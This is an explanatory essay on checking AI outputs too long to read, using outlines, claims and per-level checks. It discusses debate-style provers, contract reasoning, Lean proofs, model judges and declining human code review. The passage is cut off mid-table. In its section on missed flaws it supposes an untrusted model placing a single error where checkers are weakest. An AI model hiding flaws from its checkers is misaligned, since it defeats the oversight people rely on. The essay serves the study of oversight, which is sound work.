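# Checking long AI outputs from overall structure down to detail

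## Outputs too long for their checker to read

Level-by-level checking is a way of judging an AI output that is too long for its checker to read reliably. The checker starts with a short description of the whole output, such as an outline, then moves on to descriptions of the parts, and finally reads the text itself, often in only a few places. The output may be a report, a contract, a mathematical proof or a change to a large codebase. The method has no settled name. Relevant work comes from hierarchical reinforcement learning, AI debate, the theory of interactive proofs and the evaluation of long texts, and ranges from theorems to fairly loose analogies.

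Checking outputs that are too long to read is part of scalable oversight, which covers ways of supervising AI outputs that the supervisor could not reliably judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines the term as supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. The need can arise much earlier, because length alone can prevent a supervisor from checking an output. A competent lawyer can judge any clause of a contract but cannot read four thousand pages in a few days.

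That lawyer is a weak checker, meaning a person or model that judges short pieces reliably but cannot judge the whole output directly. A checker is weak only relative to a particular output, so the same lawyer is a strong checker of a two-page letter. A level is one layer of description of an output, such as the outline, the chapter summaries or the full text. A claim is a short statement of what a part of the output should establish or do, such as "this chapter shows that replacing the pipes costs less over thirty years than repairing them" or "this function closes the network connection exactly once".

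### Length and difficulty

A checker may be unable to evaluate an output because the output is too long to read, or because some part of it would be too hard to judge at any length. These problems are easy to confuse because the checker ends up guessing in both cases.

The experiment by Bowman and colleagues includes a task of each kind. One group of participants answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, many of which call for specialist knowledge. Such a question takes a minute to read, but the participants mostly lacked the knowledge to answer it. Another group answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test, about short stories of some 5,000 words. Any college-educated reader can follow such a story in 15 to 30 minutes, but the researchers allowed only five. Without help, participants scored 57% on the exam questions and 49% on the stories. In each group of five, the researchers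 excluded one person who did far better. With a chat assistant that itself made frequent mistakes, participants gained up to 36 percentage points and beat the assistant alone by about 10. The samples were small, at 100 questions per task, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The design is more informative, because the two scores were similar but had different causes. Another twenty minutes would have let participants finish reading a story, but it would not have taught them the chemistry needed for an exam question on organic chemistry.

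Level-by-level checking addresses length directly, because the checker reads only a short piece at each step. It addresses difficulty only if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, which depends on the material. A long calculation can be split into steps that a schoolchild could verify, while a three-line exam question is already too short to split. Other outputs can be split but still contain one hard judgement. For example, whether a clinical trial chose a suitable control group is as hard to settle in a 600-word section as in a 60,000-word report. Many outputs that people would like to check, such as long proofs, are both long and hard, and dividing up the reading successfully does not show that the remaining judgements have become easy.

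### Reading capacity in 2026

In May 2026 one engineer supervised the translation of Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that the original had 535,496 lines excluding comments. About 64 instances of Anthropic's model Claude worked on the translation at a time. It took 11 days from start to merge and added just over a million lines. Reading those lines at one per second, day and night, would take about 280 hours, which is longer than the translation took.

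Sumner, who created Bun, asks, "How do you review a PR with +1 million lines added?" (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the main code.) Before the translation from Zig to Rust began, he spent about three hours with Claude working out how patterns in one language should map to patterns in the other. Claude wrote up the result as a porting guide, which Sumner read along with a table of how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Two other instances of Claude then reviewed each piece of new code with instructions to find faults. Bun's existing tests, which did not depend on the language Bun was written in, ran more than a million checks on each of the main operating systems. Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running and that the model reviewers were catching discrepancies, and he read a good deal of the new code alongside the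 original.

A person read the short documents that governed the long one and sampled the rest. The port had advantages that few long outputs share. The old program specified what nearly every part of the new one should do, and a very large set of tests already existed. Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), which the team has since fixed. In one, a placeholder value of 64 replaced the original 2,048. That cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit.

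This is also the account of an interested party, since Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, a sceptical developer's blog post, Lockwood (2026) noted that no numbered release of the Rust version had appeared by 27 July. Sumner had made the same distinction between merging the code and releasing it. Lockwood also counted the open pull requests from the project's bot, which a person or a machine has to read too. They rose from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days, a net increase of about 67 a day.

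AI output can also be too long to check in total, even when each piece is short. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, while management tried to double output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times the early-2025 baseline and total volume rose to 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which anyone on the staff could still read, but there were far too many pull requests for the people available.

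The company closed the gap mostly by having software do the reviews. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a person wrote at least one comment also fell, from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without any comment stayed at around half.

It is hard to tell whether the code got worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that such measures miss latent defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. They studied a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, so they treat their estimates as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

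Public code shows a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the open repositories of 224 organisations with AI projects. A second person formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI authorship. The rate was typically lower for pull requests with such traces, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, though this gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. The decline is clearest among contributors the paper labels "fleet operators", whose rate of human review fell from about 50% of changes in early 2024 to below 30%.

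### A report of 60,000 words

Suppose a city asks a model whether to replace its water pipes, and the model returns a 60,000-word report. The report has 10 chapters, each with 10 sections of 600 words. Each chapter and each section has a 60-word claim. The checker, an official in the city's finance department, can reliably judge texts of up to 2,000 words but nothing longer.

The official can read the ten chapter claims, pick a chapter, read its ten section claims, pick a section and read that in full.

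| Step | Words |
|---|---|
| The 10 chapter claims | 600 |
| The 10 section claims of one chapter | 600 |
| The full text of one section | 600 |
| Total for one path | 1,800 |

An official can therefore reach any sentence in the report while still reading reliably. If they started at page one instead, they would stop reading reliably in the fourth section of the first chapter.

A path of 1,800 words leaves 99 sections unread, as well as the section claims of nine chapters. The official could decide to check everything in short readings: the chapter claims once, then each chapter claim together with its ten section claims, then each section claim together with its text. That makes 111 readings and 73,200 words, more than the report itself. Splitting does not reduce the labour of a complete check. It turns one reading that the official cannot do into 111 that the official can, and any saving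 of time has to come from leaving some of them out. (The outline needs levels of its own, incidentally. Its 110 claims add up to 6,600 words, more than three times what the official can take in at once.)

If the official read the report in thirty separate slices of 2,000 words, he or she would cover every sentence in 60,000 words of reading but miss relations between distant sentences. If chapter 2 assumes that pipes last fifty years and chapter 9 assumes eighty, the two figures fall into different slices and each looks fine on its own. Comparing every section directly with every other would mean reading 4,950 pairs of 1,200 words each, or about 5.9 million words. The official can instead use claims to compare distant parts at 60 words apiece, if the claims describe their sections accurately and mention the assumptions that matter.

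### Provers and oracles

Several terms come from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies, among other things, how a limited verifier can check the answers of a far more powerful machine. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) applies them to AI oversight. Its motivating example is a legal contract too long for experts to read in full.

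The prover is the strong, untrusted model that produces an output and argues for it, such as the model that wrote the water report in the example. An oracle is a source that answers short questions with yes or no, without giving reasons, and it usually stands for human judgement. Human judgement is scarce, so the number of queries to the oracle measures how much of it a scheme uses.

A checking procedure is sound if it rejects a wrong output with a stated probability, whatever the prover does, and complete if it accepts a correct output that the prover defends honestly. In the version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the procedure accepts with probability at least *c* when the right answer is yes and at most *s* when it is no, where *c* > 1/2 > *s*. Repeating the procedure and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between *c* and *s*. If one run accepts a correct output with probability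 0.7, the majority of three independent runs accepts it with probability 0.784, and enough further runs bring the probability as close to 1 as desired.

Neither soundness nor completeness is enough alone, since an official who rejects every report is perfectly sound and one who signs every report is perfectly complete. Soundness is demanding because it must hold "whatever the prover does". An official who always reads only the first section of each chapter will find about a tenth of the careless errors spread evenly through a report, but none of the errors that the prover keeps out of first sections. This habit is a reasonable test for carelessness but provides no soundness.

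### Outline first, or summary afterwards

The short description can be written before or after the long text. If it comes first, the checker approves the claims and the model then writes text to fit them. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of an argumentative essay. One part of the system chooses the arguments and other parts develop them, so that a person who gives reliable feedback only on text below a certain length can rate each part. Sumner likewise read the rules in his porting guide before the code existed.

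In the summary direction, a person or a model condenses an existing text for the checker. Software developers now routinely do something similar. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or to guide their review.

An approved outline and a summary can look identical on the page, with the same 110 claims and the same path of 1,800 words, but they go wrong in different ways. An outline is an instruction, which the writer may not follow or which may turn out to be a bad one. If the model finds in chapter 6 that repairing the pipes is cheaper after all, it must either depart from the approved outline or distort the finding to fit. A summary describes a text that will stay the same whether or not the description is accurate, and whoever writes the summary decides what the checker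 gets to see.

Either way, the official reads 1,800 words and wants to rely on 60,000. A 60-word claim is compatible with a vast number of 600-word sections, including many that are wrong and some that would harm the city. Why, then, would approval of the short description be evidence about the long text?

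## How a checked outline constrains the text beneath it

Approving an outline establishes only that if every section does what is claimed for it, the report does too. Someone still has to find out whether the sections do, so level-by-level checking needs two kinds of check. A decomposition check tests whether the claims of the parts, if true, are enough to establish the claim of the whole. A content check tests whether the full text of a lowest-level part does what is claimed for it.

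Suppose chapter 4 of the water report claims that over thirty years it will cost $210 million to replace the pipes and $260 million to repair them. Four of its section claims break down these totals. Replacement takes $150 million for construction and $60 million for closing roads, while repair takes $190 million for crews and $70 million for leaked water. For the decomposition check, the official confirms that these figures add up to the chapter's totals, then considers whether anything is missing. The city would have to borrow to replace the pipes, and no section claim covers interest. If interest came to $80 million, replacement would cost more than repair even though all four section claims were true. The official can find this fault without reading any of the sections, but needs a content check to find out whether road closures really cost $60 million.

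### From the sections up to the report

If every check passes and none is mistaken, the report's overall claim holds. The proof is by induction from the bottom of the tree up. Each lowest-level part does what its claim says, because its content check passed and was correct. For any larger part, assume that the claims of its own parts hold. Its decomposition check correctly found that those claims together imply the larger part's claim, so that claim holds too. In the water report, the official can therefore infer the 10 chapter claims from the 100 section claims, and the recommendation from the chapter claims.

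Control engineers apply this reasoning using contracts, which pair what a component assumes about its surroundings with what it guarantees in return. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) writes a contract as two sets of behaviours, *A* for the assumptions and *G* for the guarantees, in a standard form where a component has no obligations once its assumptions fail. A contract (*A*₂, *G*₂) refines (*A*₁, *G*₁) if *A*₂ ⊇ *A*₁ and *G*₂ ⊆ *G*₁, so the lower-level contract assumes no more about its surroundings and guarantees no less. *Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming* (2021) explains that if one contract refines a second and the second refines a third, then the first refines the third, so nobody has to compare the bottom level directly with the top.

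*From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) describes AGREE, a tool that automates the decomposition checks for embedded systems. AGREE works one layer at a time, proving each component's contract using only the contracts of its direct subcomponents. Engineers must verify the lowest-level components by other means, and a mistake there can make the whole result wrong.

The induction holds only under certain conditions, which are easy to meet in a formal system and hard to meet in prose. One is that claims must be precise enough to test. Almost any text satisfies "this chapter discusses costs", and that claim doesn't support any conclusion about the recommendation. A vague claim can also change meaning between checks. If a section claims that repairs are "affordable", one reader may approve the section because the city could pay for them this year, while another approves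 the chapter because they take "affordable" to mean that the city could pay every year.

The parts must also affect one another only through their claims. The official checks section 4.2 alongside only its own 60-word claim. If chapter 1 defines "cost" to exclude labour and the claim does not mention this, the official will misread a figure that looks clear. Contradictions between distant sections arise in the same way. In software, two functions can each match their descriptions and still fail together because one overwrites a value that the other is about to read.

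Finally, every piece of text has to belong to some part of the tree. An appendix that no claim covers goes unchecked. This is especially risky in contracts, where a schedule of definitions at the back can change the meaning of every clause before it.

### What the checks cost to read

| Check | Number | Words in each | Total words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition: the 10 chapter claims | 1 | 600 | 600 |
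| Decomposition: a chapter claim and its 10 section claims | 10 | 660 | 6,600 |
| Content: a section claim and its text | 100 | 660 | 66,000 |
| All checks | 111 | | 73,200 |

The total exceeds the length of the report by 13,200 words, or 22%, because the official reads every claim twice, once beside its neighbours and once with the material under it. (The count leaves out the report's own claim, which adds a sentence or two.)

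The official can avoid doing all this reading in several ways. The 111 checks can be split among 111 colleagues who each read for about three minutes, though the city still pays for all the hours. An opponent can challenge one section, so the official reads only a single path of 1,800 words. The official can also check a random sample of sections and accept some risk of missing errors in the rest. Otherwise, the order of the checks can save work by letting the official reject the output early.

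Suppose the city receives 100 such reports. In 30 of them the chapter claims do not support the recommendation, in another 30 a single chapter has section claims that do not support it, and the remaining 40 are sound. An official who works from the top down rejects each report in the first group after 600 words. In the second group, the official reads the section claims of 5.5 chapters on average before finding the fault, so a rejection takes about 4,230 words. Each sound report takes the full 73,200 words. The official reads about 3.1 million words in total, compared with 7.3 million if every check were completed. Sound reports account for 95% of those 3.1 million words, so early rejection helps most when many outputs have faults that their outlines reveal. It helps even more if the model submits the outline before it writes the text, because the model then doesn't write 60,000 words for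 a report that would be rejected on its outline.

Programmers have long relied on early rejection to search through many candidates. Niklaus Wirth's *Program Development by Stepwise Refinement* (1971) uses the example of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. There are about 4.4 billion ways to place the queens, and Wirth estimated that a computer testing one every 100 microseconds would take about 7 hours to find one that works. Allowing only one queen in each column leaves about 16.8 million arrangements and reduces the time to 100 seconds. A program that places the queens column by column, and backs up whenever two conflict, finds a solution after testing 876 partial arrangements, which takes 0.09 seconds.

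The last method works because adding queens never removes a conflict. If the queens in the first two columns attack each other, the program can discard all 262,144 ways of filling the other six columns. As Wirth points out, a partial arrangement without conflicts may still not lead to a solution, so passing an early test proves much less than failing one. Similarly, if an outline's chapter claims do not support the recommendation, text that establishes only those claims will not support it either. Even when the claims do support it, the sections may still be wrong. However, a writer can depart from the outline, so a report may contain a good argument that its outline leaves out. An official who checks only the outline could then reject a correct report.

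### Missed flaws and false alarms

Human and model checkers make mistakes, and they have many opportunities to do so in 111 checks. Suppose each check has a different flaw to find and misses it 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one miss is then 1 − 0.99¹¹¹, or about 67%.

This figure matters to an editor who wants to repair every flaw. It is little help in judging whether the official will approve a bad report, because the official rejects a report if any check finds a flaw, and it is practically impossible for all 111 checks to miss. A bad report is most likely to be approved when it has a single flaw in a single section. Only one check can catch that flaw, and it misses 1% of the time. The other 110 have nothing to find, so the risk remains 1% whether the report has 100 sections or 10,000.

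Soundness has to hold whatever the prover does, and a prover that knows the checkers will put its one flaw where they are weakest. If 110 checks each miss 1% of flaws and one more, on the hydrology of old pipes, misses 30%, the risk for the whole report is 30%. The average miss rate, about 1.3%, badly understates that risk.

False alarms add up as a report gets longer. If each check wrongly rejects a good part 1% of the time, a flawless report has the same 67% chance of drawing at least one objection. The official could have a second reader examine each objection and reject the report only if both agree. If the readers are independent, the chance of wrongly rejecting a flawless report falls to about 1.1%, but the official now misses a single real flaw about 2% of the time, because either reader can overlook it. Assuming independence is optimistic, particularly if one model does all the checks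 and misunderstands the same term in every section.

### Constraints passed down through a program

Wirth wanted to teach programming as a sequence of design decisions. A programmer following his method writes a short program in invented instructions, then replaces each instruction with more detailed ones until a computer can run the result. His first version of the queens program tries a column. If it finds a safe square, it sets a queen there and moves on to the next column; otherwise it goes back. The finished program still has this structure.

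One of the detailed instructions removes a queen by marking its row and its two diagonals as free. This works because the program places queens only on safe squares and removes the latest queen first, so two queens never stand in the same row. If they did, removing one would mark the row free while the other was still in it. Someone who checks the instruction needs to know both facts about the program, which come from the structure above the instruction, so a good claim would state them: "given that the queen stood on a safe square and that all later queens have gone, this frees its row and diagonals".

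Wirth argued for his steps in ordinary prose. McKeeman (1975), in *On preventing programming languages from interfering with programming*, proposed expressing each step as a proof and applied the idea across two steps of an eight-queens program. This turns each refinement into a decomposition check. Wirth also insisted that students learn to revoke earlier decisions, if necessary all the way back to the top. Similarly, if work on chapter 6 shows that repairs are cheaper, the model should be able to send the outline back for revision.

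### When parts rely on one another

Assume-guarantee reasoning extends the method to parts that run at the same time. An engineer shows that each part keeps its guarantee as long as the others keep theirs. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) illustrates this with a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, *a* and *b*. One process subtracts *b* from *a* whenever *a* is larger, and another subtracts *a* from *b* whenever *b* is larger.

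Suppose a programmer implements the first process in two steps, copying *b* into a private variable and then subtracting the copy from *a*. If *b* changed between the steps, the process would subtract an out-of-date value, so the implementation is correct only if *b* stays fixed while *a* is larger. The second process meets this condition because it changes *b* only when *b* is larger. An engineer can therefore verify the first process using one short statement about the second, without reading how the second works. A section on loan repayments can likewise rely on a fifteen-year construction period if that is another section's claim.

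This kind of reliance can be circular. *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (Rushby, 2001) gives an example with two variables, *x* and *y*, that both start at 0. One component sets *x* to 1 once *y* equals 1, and the other sets *y* to 1 once *x* equals 1. If *y* eventually equals 1, so does *x*, and vice versa, so each component passes its check. Yet the two can wait for each other forever. The water report would have the same defect if chapter 3 based its demand forecast on the water price in chapter 7, and chapter 7 based that price on the forecast. The induction fails in such a case because the chain of support never reaches a section that doesn't rely on another.

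Two parts can also share an error. Barringer, Giannakopoulou and Pasareanu, in *Proof Rules for Automated Compositional Verification through Learning*, consider two identical components that can both take their actions in the wrong order. Each component behaves correctly if the other is assumed to be correct, so the pair passes a naive circular rule even though the two go wrong together. The fix is to also require that the two assumptions not both exclude the same bad behaviour.

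Circular reliance can still be harmless. Abadi and Lamport describe two processes that keep copying each other's variable, both starting at 0. Each variable stays at 0 as long as the other does. The circular conclusion that both stay at 0 is correct, because whichever process changed its variable first would break its guarantee before the other had broken anything. This argument works for guarantees that can only be broken at a particular moment, such as "always 0", but not for "eventually 1", which a process can violate by waiting forever.

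The rule Rushby verifies uses this ordering in time. Each component must be right at the next moment if the other has been right up to now, and the proof is by induction over moments. The rule is sound, but some correct systems fail it. Maier proves in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* that no rule of this type in his formal setting can be both sound and complete.

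If each section of a report may rely only on claims established in earlier sections, the sections cannot depend on each other circularly.

### Structured proofs

Leslie Lamport imposes such an order on mathematical proofs. In *How to Write a Proof*, he recalls that he had been getting lost in the details of long proofs. He took the idea of hierarchy from programmers, who had long used it to handle complexity. In his scheme, a proof is a short list of numbered steps, and each step has a proof that may itself be a list of steps. He finds proofs easiest to read with about 4 to 10 steps at each level.

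In *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport (2011) rewrites a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's calculus textbook. The theorem is that a function *f* whose derivative is positive throughout an interval is increasing there. Spivak picks two points *a* < *b* in the interval. By the Mean Value Theorem, the derivative equals (*f*(*b*) − *f*(*a*))/(*b* − *a*) at some point between them. This quotient must be positive, so *f*(*b*) > *f*(*a*), which is where the proof ends.

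Lamport requires every proof to end with a step, labeled Q.E.D., showing that the preceding steps establish the proof's goal. This step builds a decomposition check into the proof. Spivak's version fails the check because it never explains why *f*(*b*) > *f*(*a*) for these two points makes the function increasing. The proof also begins by picking two points from the interval, although the textbook's definition allows an interval with only one. Lamport fixes both problems with a new first step: it is enough to assume that *a* and *b* lie in the interval with *a* < *b*, and to prove that *f*(*b*) > *f*(*a*).

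The new assumptions then constrain the lower levels. The step that uses the Mean Value Theorem expands into three smaller ones, which show that *f* is differentiable between *a* and *b*, that it is therefore continuous there, and that the theorem applies. The original proof never mentioned continuity, although the theorem requires it. Lamport also restricts what each step may cite. The proof of step 3.3.4 may cite earlier steps in its own list (3.3.1 to 3.3.3) and at the levels above (3.1, 3.2, 1 and 2). It may not cite step 2.4.1, which might depend on assumptions that held only inside step 2. Someone checking step 3.3.4 can therefore read seven statements and ignore their proofs.

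The evidence that structured proofs catch errors comes mostly from Lamport's own work. Since 1991 he has used them for nearly every proof of more than about ten lines. He writes that they make eliminating errors "possible, not inevitable". One mathematician used a structured proof to look for a known error in a topology textbook, but found it only when he typed the proof out for Lamport to read. A proof assistant, which checks formal proofs by machine, would have rejected the faulty step, but writing for one takes much more work.

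### An AI agent with a verifier for each level

Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, apply the same pairing to AI agents. They start from the V-model in software engineering, which matches each stage of design with a stage of testing. Their design has three levels: the request, the plan that divides it into subtasks, and the individual steps. One verifier checks each step's result against the step's specification, another checks the assembled results against the plan, and a third checks the final answer against the request. Rejected work goes back to the level where the fault arose. If an agent runs out of retries, it gives no answer and reports which level failed.

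Afoud and Wu built the verifiers for steps and final answers but not the one for assembled results. They tested the system on five questions from the MuSiQue dataset, each of which required combining four facts in sequence, usually from 20 paragraphs that were mostly distractions. Every configuration used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Some added both "gates", which are fixed rules in code, such as a test that the answer is not empty, and "guards", which stop the agent from repeating itself but do not judge its work. One of these also added model "judges".

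| Configuration | Runs | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent with planner | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent with guards and gates | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| The same, with planner | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| The same, with planner and judges | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Adding a planner to the verified agent reduced its correct answers from eight in ten to one in ten. Across all the verified configurations, 1 of the 12 runs that carried out a plan succeeded, compared with 12 of the 15 runs without a plan. The planned runs also took 43% more steps on average.

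One failure shows how a bad plan can pass every check on its steps. The agent had to name the son of an Italian navigator who had explored a coast for England, with the continent identified through the birthplace of a man named Ignacio Esparza. The agent correctly found that Esparza was born in Guadalajara, but its next subtask returned the wrong person, Giovanni Battista Caviglia. The plan's next step was to find the explorer of "the region" in that result, although the result was a person, and the agent answered James Cook. The step verifier accepted every result because each was non-empty, of the expected type and present in a retrieved paragraph. Afoud and Wu argue that the missing verifier would have caught the mismatch between a person and a region. A decomposition check could have caught it earlier, since one line of the plan was to find a navigator and the next treated the answer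 as a region.

The judged configuration included a decomposition check, in which a model judge assessed whether a plan's subtasks would answer the question if they all succeeded. The judge rejected all five plans, typically because a plan did not guarantee that two descriptions referred to the same thing. No plan can guarantee what a search will return, so this standard was impossible to meet. The system then fell back on answering without a plan, which produced all four correct answers in that row.

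The sample is too small for statistical conclusions, and Afoud and Wu draw none. They report that the second pass over the five questions gave exactly the same results as the first for both the verified agent and its version with a planner, so ten runs amount to five observations. An exact repeat should also give an even number of correct answers, which is hard to reconcile with a score of one in ten. The improvement from zero to eight may come more from the guards than from the gates, because a guard alone could have stopped the endless repetition that made the unverified agents fail.

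The comparison with and without a planner avoids that problem, since both versions had guards and gates, but a tight step budget could also explain the result. Four subtasks shared 12 steps, leaving three for each, just enough to search, read and answer once. Most planned runs failed in the first or second subtask, so a verifier for assembled results would have had little to check, and a larger budget might have helped more. Afoud and Wu plan to build the missing verifier for software tasks, where a test suite can show whether individually correct changes work together.

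## What checks each level: people, model judges and formal tools

People, models or ordinary software could carry out the 111 checks on the water report. Whoever sets them up must decide how finely to split the report and, separately, what to compare each piece with. A sentence saying that road closures cost $60 million is easy to read, but reading it in isolation does not show whether the figure is right.

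*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) defines a verdict's anchor as whatever the verdict ultimately rests on. Suppose one official has a model rate the plausibility of all 3,000 or so sentences in the report, while another compares a single chapter total with the invoices from the city's last pipe replacement. The sentence ratings are far more detailed, but they rest on a model's opinion, so they are no better anchored than the same model's opinion of the whole report. The invoices are real evidence about the total, although they cannot show which sentence is wrong.

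Yin reviewed 17 papers on layered or hierarchical verification and found "level" used in at least five senses, including granularity and the anchor, which is where a verdict comes from. Yin's own scale ranks anchors. The lowest is a model's claim that its own work is correct. Above it come rules taken from the task, such as a requirement that the report have ten chapters, then independent facts such as measurements, and finally formal systems that can settle a question completely. The scale doesn't measure how often a verdict is right. It is also harder to apply than it looks. Model raters who had not seen Yin's answers agreed with them only moderately (kappa of 0.43 to 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

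An anchor's errors must also be independent of the errors it is meant to catch. Yin puts a second model's opinion at the bottom of the scale because two models may make the same mistakes. Rerunning a calculation is somewhat better, but it checks only the arithmetic. If the report's spreadsheet uses the wrong price for pipes, every rerun will give the same wrong total.

A model judge can be reliable if someone gives it the right answer. *LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds writing tasks around known answers. In one task, a script generates a sales table with questions and answers about it. A model then writes a report on the table, and a judge checks the report for those answers. The judge only has to match text, which is much easier than analysing the sales. The city can't check its report this way because it doesn't already have the answers.

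### Missing items

A check on what a text contains may not reveal what it leaves out. In one of Yin's examples, a model had to find every value of *a* that satisfied a condition. It answered 2, and substitution confirmed that 2 worked, but the correct answer was 0 and 2. Substitution could not reveal the missing 0 because it tested only values the model had proposed. Yin's remedy was to have algebra software solve for *a* and compare the full set of solutions with the model's answer.

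Chapter 4 of the water report makes the same kind of error by leaving out interest. A decomposition check catches this only if the checker knows what such a chapter should include, and no software can list every cost of replacing a city's pipes.

Reliable tools can also miss errors when a problem has been split into the wrong parts. Yin built an agent that split mathematical problems into parts, solved them and checked the results with software that had passed all 42 of its own tests. On 20 problems, the agent got 16, 15 and 13 right in three runs. The same model got all 20 right each time without the splitting or checking. Most of the agent's errors came from how the model split the problems, which the software did not check. The trial was very small and the problems were evidently easy for the model, so it cannot show how well verification would work on harder ones.

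### What each instrument suits

| Instrument | Where it works best | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Functions and assembled programs | Requirements that no test covers |
| Type checkers | The joins between parts of a program | A wrong value of the right type |
| Proof assistants | Every step of a formal proof | Whether the theorem is the intended one |
| Source lookup | Facts and figures in a section | Errors in the source, or a better source that nobody opened |
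| Model judges | Short passages of prose | Mistakes that the judge shares with the writer |
| People | The purpose, the definitions and the outline | Most of a long text |

How well a test catches errors depends heavily on who writes it. *VERAS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to schedule 36 operations in a hospital with only one robotic scope. Neither the agent's program nor the checks it wrote for that program accounted for the fact that two operating rooms could not use the scope at once, so the impossible schedule passed. An independent evaluator rejected it. More tests from the same agent might not have helped, because the agent had overlooked the requirement itself.

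Ma and colleagues' system includes checkers built from the task's requirements and a model that starts with a fresh context and looks for violations. The system solved 46 of 107 planning problems, while the published score for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using the same underlying model, was 38. They did not control for the amount of computation, and they used the benchmark's results during development, so the difference may overstate the benefit.

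Type checkers cover every line of a program, including lines that no test runs, but they check very little about each one. For example, a type checker would accept either 64 or 2,048 as Bun's placeholder value, because both are whole numbers. In one of Yin's coding trials, a type checker flagged an error that the test suite had missed, and the model fixed it in one round. Yin could measure little else, because the model solved all 164 standard problems without type information.

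The natural way to check a factual report's content is to look up its sources. A lookup can establish that a figure appears in a document, but the figure may still be the wrong one to use, like the wrong name that Afoud and Wu's step verifier accepted. Someone also has to choose the document. If a city changed a number between its draft and final budgets, a lookup in the draft will confirm the old number.

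People are the obvious choice to judge whether the report answers the city's question, because they set the city's goals. They are less reliable at repetitive checks. Yin asked a model to diagnose fictional patients and wrote a simple rule that flagged confident diagnoses made without enough laboratory results. The rule caught all three such cases, including one that a human reviewer had marked as correct.

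### A theorem for people, a proof for the machine

Formal mathematics divides the checking most cleanly between people and tools. A person reads the definitions and the statement of the theorem, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of the proof, which may run to thousands of lines that nobody reads. If the statement is right and Lean's small core program works correctly, the theorem holds even if the model that wrote the proof is untrustworthy.

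The person's part is short but can go wrong. Suppose a model has to prove that every network with two given properties can survive the loss of any one link. If the formal definitions make the two properties incompatible, no network has both, and Lean will accept a proof of a theorem that is true only because it applies to nothing. Yin notes this weakness in Safe, a system that uses Lean to check a model's reasoning step by step. The model also writes the statements that Lean checks, and nothing checks whether those statements mean what they should.

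Lean also supports checking from the top down. A mathematician or a model can write a proof sketch that lists the intermediate claims and marks each missing proof with the word "sorry". Lean then checks that the intermediate claims imply the theorem, a check that Lamport's Q.E.D. step leaves to a reader. Another program can try to fill the gaps, and nobody has to trust that program because Lean checks whatever it produces. One weakness is that Lean accepts a sketch even if an intermediate claim is false. The only sign of the error is that every attempt to prove the claim fails, which can also happen when a claim is true but difficult.

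OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August 2026, shows how this works on research problems. An internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, people used the same model to write them up, and the model then formalized each one in Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the manuscript was 249 pages long and that the Lean files contained no "sorry", the placeholder Lean accepts in place of a missing proof.

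That count rules out marked gaps but not additional assumptions, which a Lean file can declare as axioms, although Lean can list the axioms any theorem depends on. The count also doesn't show that each formal statement matches the open problem. The model wrote the formal versions, so a specialist still needs to compare them with the original problems. Lean checks only its own files, so the 249 pages of prose could contain a mistake that the formal proof avoids, which matters to anyone who wants to learn the argument from them.

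In October 2026 OpenAI released another 722 manuscripts under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors, so a specialist has to read those arguments. OpenAI had similarly acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of its February attempts at ten research problems is hard to establish without expert review.

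Lean proofs for all 722 would greatly reduce the reading but not eliminate it, because a specialist would still have to compare each formal statement with the original problem. At an hour each, this would take about 18 working weeks.

### LIFT: one requirement and one passage

Most reports cannot be expressed in Lean, so model judges do much of the checking. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to show a judge only the passage it needs. Its benchmark has 784 writing tasks. Most give the writing model a topic, an outline and requirements for particular sections, such as covering the history of a tournament or writing in German. Ordinary code checks the language and counts words. A judge, the open model Gemma-4-31B, rates how well a passage meets each content requirement from 1 to 5, and 4 or more passes.

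People labeled 305 passages and found that 227 met the requirement being checked and 78 did not. Several models then judged the same passages under two conditions. In one, the judge received the original instructions and the complete document. In the other, it received a short request for the relevant section and only the passage that the requirement governed.

| Judge | Text shown | Bad passages rejected (of 78) | Good passages rejected (of 227) | Macro-F1 |
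|---|---|---|---|---|
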